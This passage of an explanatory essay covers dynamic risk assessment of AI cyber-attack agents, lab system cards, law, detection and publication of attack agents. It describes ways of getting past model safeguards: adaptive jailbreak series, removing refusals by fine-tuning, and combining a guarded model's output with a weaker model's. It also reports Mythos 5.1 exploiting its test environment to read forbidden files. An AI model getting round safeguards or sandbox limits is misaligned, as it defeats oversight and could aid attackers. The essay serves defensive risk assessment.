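Assessing the risk to stateful targets requires a different test from single attempts at undefended CTF tasks. A realistic test would include a defender and let the operator improve the agent on other tasks beforehand.

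### What the laboratories do now

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 appeared two days apart in September. Both companies varied the budget in at least some of their hacking tests.

| | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attempts per task | 5 on ExploitBench, 4 on SRE-Bench | 5 on ExploitBench, in each of two versions |
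| Length of an attempt | ExploitGym scores at different token counts | 300 turns on ExploitBench, 2 and 6 hours on ExploitGym |
| Scaffolding | OpenAI's own Codex software in the longest tests, with up to 64 subagents | The benchmark designers' scaffolding on ExploitBench |
| Self-training or workflow search before the test | None reported | None reported |

ExploitBench shows why the budget has to appear next to the score. It tests agents on 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome and awards up to 16 points for progress on each. OpenAI and Anthropic report percentages under nearly the same name, but OpenAI bases its percentage on five attempts and Anthropic on three chosen at random. Extra attempts can raise the score but not lower it, so the two percentages aren't comparable.

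Anthropic also tested a version of ExploitBench in which the scaffolding prompted the agent to keep trying whenever it gave up early. The average rose from 11.8 points to 12.6. The gain is modest, but someone running an attack agent could make the same change in minutes.

OpenAI describes its results as a "lower bound" and warns that fine-tuning, longer runs or different scaffolding could reveal more capability. In an August update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI had written that it tests at maximum reasoning effort to get an "upper bound". The two descriptions are compatible if the upper bound applies to the settings a customer can choose and the lower bound applies to what an attacker might achieve by changing the agent. The lower bound is the relevant one for assessing attackers.

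One of OpenAI's longest tests resembles practising on an easier target. Astra took 29 hours to break into a browser, but experts then found that the build lacked some of the usual protections. OpenAI asked Astra to adapt its work to the official release, and this took another 12 hours. OpenAI doesn't report how long Astra would have taken to break into the official release from scratch, so we can't tell how much the earlier success helped.

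Laboratories can test how much an agent improves an AI system within a fixed compute budget, since OpenAI already does so for another risk. In PostTrainBench Lite, an agent has five hours on one H100 chip to train an open model to do better on a chosen benchmark, less than the Princeton-led team's budget of eight GPU-hours. The benchmarks cover mathematics, programming and tool use, but not hacking.

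Both companies also test their safeguards more dynamically than they test their models' hacking skills. OpenAI measures how often a model avoids giving harmful help across a whole series of adaptive attacks, and one successful attack makes the series a failure. Anthropic gives an automated attacker 400 calls to the model. The attacker gets feedback on which requests the safeguards block and can return to an earlier point to try something else.

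A dynamic test matters most when a model is close to a risk threshold. OpenAI has already placed Astra at its Critical level for cybersecurity, so evidence that an attacker could improve it further wouldn't change the classification. Anthropic places Mythos 5.1 in the lower of its two cyber risk tiers, partly because it has "yet to see novel offensive capability", but says the model is getting closer to the higher tier. A test that let the agent improve could plausibly change Anthropic's choice of tier.

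Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also has a capability level for cyber misuse. Google DeepMind (2025) says it applies safety measures before a model reaches such a level, and in April 2026 it added lower "tracked" levels in some domains. Applying measures early leaves a margin for improvements that users make later, but someone has to measure those improvements to know whether the margin is enough.

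### Could a dynamic test make any model look dangerous?

Sceptics can also object that if scores keep rising with more attempts, as the formula for repeated attempts predicts, a tester who wants an alarming result can keep going and a developer who wants a reassuring one can stop early. Testers who try many versions of an agent and report the best will also report some scores that are high by chance.

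A tester should set a fixed budget for improving the agent, because otherwise the test has no clear end point. Wei and colleagues set theirs at eight GPU-hours, so their test measures how much better an attacker could make the agent for $36. The tester should choose the budget before seeing any scores and spend the same amount on an older model for comparison. If an attacker could reach the same score with a model that is already public, the new one adds little risk.

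Choosing a budget still requires a judgement about attackers. A criminal group can easily afford a few dozen dollars, and a government could spend millions, so it makes sense to report results for several budgets. Wei calls computing power "an imperfect, but convenient" measure. It doesn't count the attacker's working time, and a fixed sum buys more as models become more efficient. Irregular, which tested Astra for OpenAI, estimated that Astra cost about a third as much per success as GPT-5.6 Sol at the same price per token. A $36 budget would therefore have bought about three times as many successes as with the previous model.

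### Why open-weight models are the hardest case

A commercial model is itself a stateful target for an attacker, because the provider can watch for suspicious patterns and close accounts. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra refuses more kinds of cyber request for accounts the company considers risky. In OpenAI's tests with prompts designed to get around refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At that rate, if attempts were independent, an attacker with 20 tries would still have an 83% chance of getting past Astra's refusals at least once, though monitoring and account bans make it harder to get that many tries.

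An attacker can run an open-weight model privately, copy it and start again as often as they like. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) note in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that fine-tuning on a small set of examples can remove a model's refusals, and that the developer can't update the safeguards on copies people have already downloaded. A pre-release assessment therefore has to cover whatever anyone might later do with the model, including with methods that don't exist yet.

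OpenAI tried to estimate the worst case before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. Its researchers trained the model, as an attacker might, to be as good as possible at CTF tasks. Even then it performed worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its High risk level for cybersecurity. OpenAI says the results contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss.

This is a sensible way to test an open model, but the result goes out of date. The test compared the model with the models and methods of August 2025, while the weights remain available indefinitely. In 2026, for example, open models scored an average of 13.6 percentage points higher with CyberEvolver than with plain repetition. Suppose a developer considers a score of 50% too dangerous and its worst-case version reaches 45%. A later improvement of that size would raise the score to 58.6%, and the developer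 could not withdraw the model. Open-weight releases therefore need a wider safety margin than commercial ones.

Restricting open models would also hinder defenders, because they use the same skills as attackers. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders find frontier models often refuse their requests. Defenders can adapt an open model to answer such requests.

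OpenAI's alternative is to vet defenders and give them less restricted models. One tier of its Daybreak programme offers GPT-5.6 Sol without the system-level cyber safeguards, and the other offers a specialised model for checking exploits and for more advanced research. OpenAI can withdraw this access, which isn't possible once someone has downloaded a model. But it has to vet people well and keep their accounts secure, and its own threat model includes attackers who take over a trusted user's account.

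### Foreseeable changes and the law

Under US negligence law, a court may ask whether a developer could have foreseen the risk that led to the harm. Wei argues that the range of results an attacker can reach on a small budget may be a better guide to foreseeability than a single score. A developer would have difficulty calling a change unforeseeable if researchers had published its effect and its $36 cost. The argument is probably stronger because most of the gain came from plain retries, and trying again after a failure is an ordinary way to use an AI model.

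Causation is harder to establish, as Anthropic's outside tests of Claude Fable 5.1 illustrate. Fable 5.1 is the same model as Mythos 5.1, with stricter safeguards. Testers at Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to get working exploits for known flaws from Fable, and never succeeded using Fable alone. In four sessions they got one by combining Fable's harmless-looking output with the work of a weaker model, which supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well unaided, but it doesn't report testing this. The answer would matter to a court, because if the weaker model could have produced the exploit alone, Fable arguably contributed nothing. Testers can settle the question by giving the weaker model the same task and budget on its own.

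California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have applied to modified models too. Under the final bill, a covered model fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10²⁵ operations counted as a "covered model derivative" and stayed under the same rules as the original. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision commonly used for training, so eight hours on one comes to roughly 3 × 10¹⁹, a millionth of the limit. The original developer would therefore have had responsibilities for changes on the scale of the Princeton-led experiment, if the model was large enough for the bill to cover.

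California's 2025 Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) relies mainly on disclosure. Developers of the largest models must publish a report when they release a new model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The biggest companies must also publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks and how they decide whether a modification is substantial. The law doesn't prescribe a testing budget or a list of modifications to test. Its reporting rules suit developers who update their own models much better than criminals who alter downloaded copies.

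The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to requiring dynamic evaluation. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For models that pose systemic risks, signatories agree to match the efforts of realistic misusers when they test what a model can do. The things testers can adjust include computing power at the time of use, scaffolding, tools and fine-tuning. Separate EU guidelines generally treat a company that modifies a model as its new provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. An attacker's small changes take far less than that, so the testing that matters is the original provider's.

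Without required tests, liability law could discourage developers from measuring how easily attackers can improve a model, because the results would be evidence that the developer knew of the risk. A developer that never tests can plead ignorance, and a duty to test takes away much of that advantage.

### Detecting attack agents

Better risk assessments don't protect an organisation that an agent is already attacking. In a May 2026 report, Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues divide defence into four layers: slowing the spread of dangerous capabilities, hardening targets, detecting attack agents and disrupting them. They want governments and companies to make detection a strategic priority, because defenders can't respond to an attack they haven't noticed and policymakers have little data on how common attack agents are.

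They also argue that even modest improvements in detection could sharply reduce attackers' chances. A simple model suggests why this is plausible when attackers rely on retries. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and after each failure the defender has a probability d of noticing the attacker and shutting them out for good. An attacker who keeps trying eventually gets in with probability

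p / (p + d − pd)

| Chance of detection after each failure | Agent that succeeds 10% of the time | Agent that succeeds 50% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 53% | 91% |
| 50% | 18% | 67% |
| 100% | 10% | 50% |

Even a 10% chance of detection nearly halves the weaker agent's chance of success. It makes much less difference to the stronger agent, which often succeeds without a failed attempt for the defender to notice. Detection therefore works better against extra attempts than against lasting gains in skill. It also doesn't help while an attacker practises on a private copy.

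Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect detection to be difficult. Agents can vary their behaviour, so a known pattern may not stay useful for long. Attackers can also spread the work over several companies' models, in which case no provider sees the whole operation, and a large campaign could hit many sectors at once. The report proposes five measures:

- Verifiable identifiers for agents that deal with critical infrastructure, such as power and water companies.
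- Decoy systems designed to attract attack agents and record how they behave.
- AI tools that sort through security alerts.
- A common format for reporting malicious agents.
- An international exchange where AI companies and cloud providers pool what they see.

An attacker won't apply for an identifier, so identifiers mainly help by making unidentified agents stand out. This works only if most legitimate agents have one, and the report recommends that governments require or encourage critical infrastructure operators to adopt them. Records of what every agent does could also expose a lot about its users, which is presumably one reason the report recommends investing in privacy-preserving technology. Decoys need less coordination, and organisations that already run them could start collecting data on agents now. An attack agent may also learn the wrong lessons from decoys, as the earlier experiments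 with them suggest.

The exchange could help show whether an agent improved from one victim to the next, which public reports of attacks leave open. Investigators first have to know that the same agent attacked both. Separate victims can rarely establish this, but an organisation that sees records from many of them might.

It is debatable whether detection deserves priority over hardening. Many of the AI-assisted attacks that agencies described in November 2026 used default passwords and old flaws, which organisations can fix without detecting an attacker. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect agents to become too fast for defences that depend on human analysis, including patching, which is a reason to automate patching as well as detection. Hardening also lowers p in the formula, so it still helps when an agent would otherwise get in on its first try.

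### Should researchers publish attack agents?

Defenders can test their systems realistically only if someone builds good attack agents. Zhuo and colleagues argue that the AI research community should build such agents deliberately. They write that an attacker with thousands of targets can profit even from an agent that usually fails, so defenders should have their own agents before attackers do, to show which flaws an attacker could actually exploit.

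Their plan goes beyond testing existing agents. In February 2026 they complained that attack agents "do not accumulate experience or improve their strategies over time". They propose training agents in simulated networks where success is easy to verify, which would mean defenders building the kind of self-improving agent described as a risk in dynamic risk assessments.

One concern is that attackers can also use whatever researchers publish. Wei and colleagues, who released their study's code, acknowledge this but judge that the benefit of better risk assessment outweighs the possible misuse. They don't try to measure the benefit or the misuse. The concern is realistic, since attackers already use freely available penetration-testing agents.

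*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* proposes restricting access to the strongest attack agents, so the disagreement is narrower than its title suggests. Zhuo and colleagues would test each version of an agent, assign it to a release tier according to its ability, and keep dangerous ones in isolated, audited environments. The public would get separate defensive agents trained on what the attack agents found.

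The weakest part of this plan is containment. Zhuo and colleagues argue against relying on access controls because restricted models can leak or others can rebuild them. The same is true of a restricted attack agent. Isolation can also fail, as it did in the Hugging Face incident. An outside tester also saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files it shouldn't have been able to reach, though Anthropic rated that incident as low in severity. Zhuo and colleagues concede that ensuring only responsible researchers use such agents is a significant challenge.

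Part of the dispute is now out of date, because laboratories are already producing very capable attack agents, whether or not academics build more. Astra, a model that OpenAI offers to the general public with safeguards, has found previously unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system and turned them into working exploits. The case for academic work is strongest where it gives defenders something that the laboratories' vetted-access programmes don't, such as independent tests or agents for organisations that can't get access.

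Researchers can also withhold some of their work. Publishing a score and its budget helps risk assessors a great deal and attackers very little, but attackers could immediately use a trained agent that works on new targets. The Princeton-led code is somewhere between the two in its usefulness to attackers, and probably added little risk because its methods were simple and mostly familiar from other fields. OpenAI published how long Astra's exploits took and what they achieved, but withheld the names of the products and the details of the exploits because some systems might still be vulnerable.
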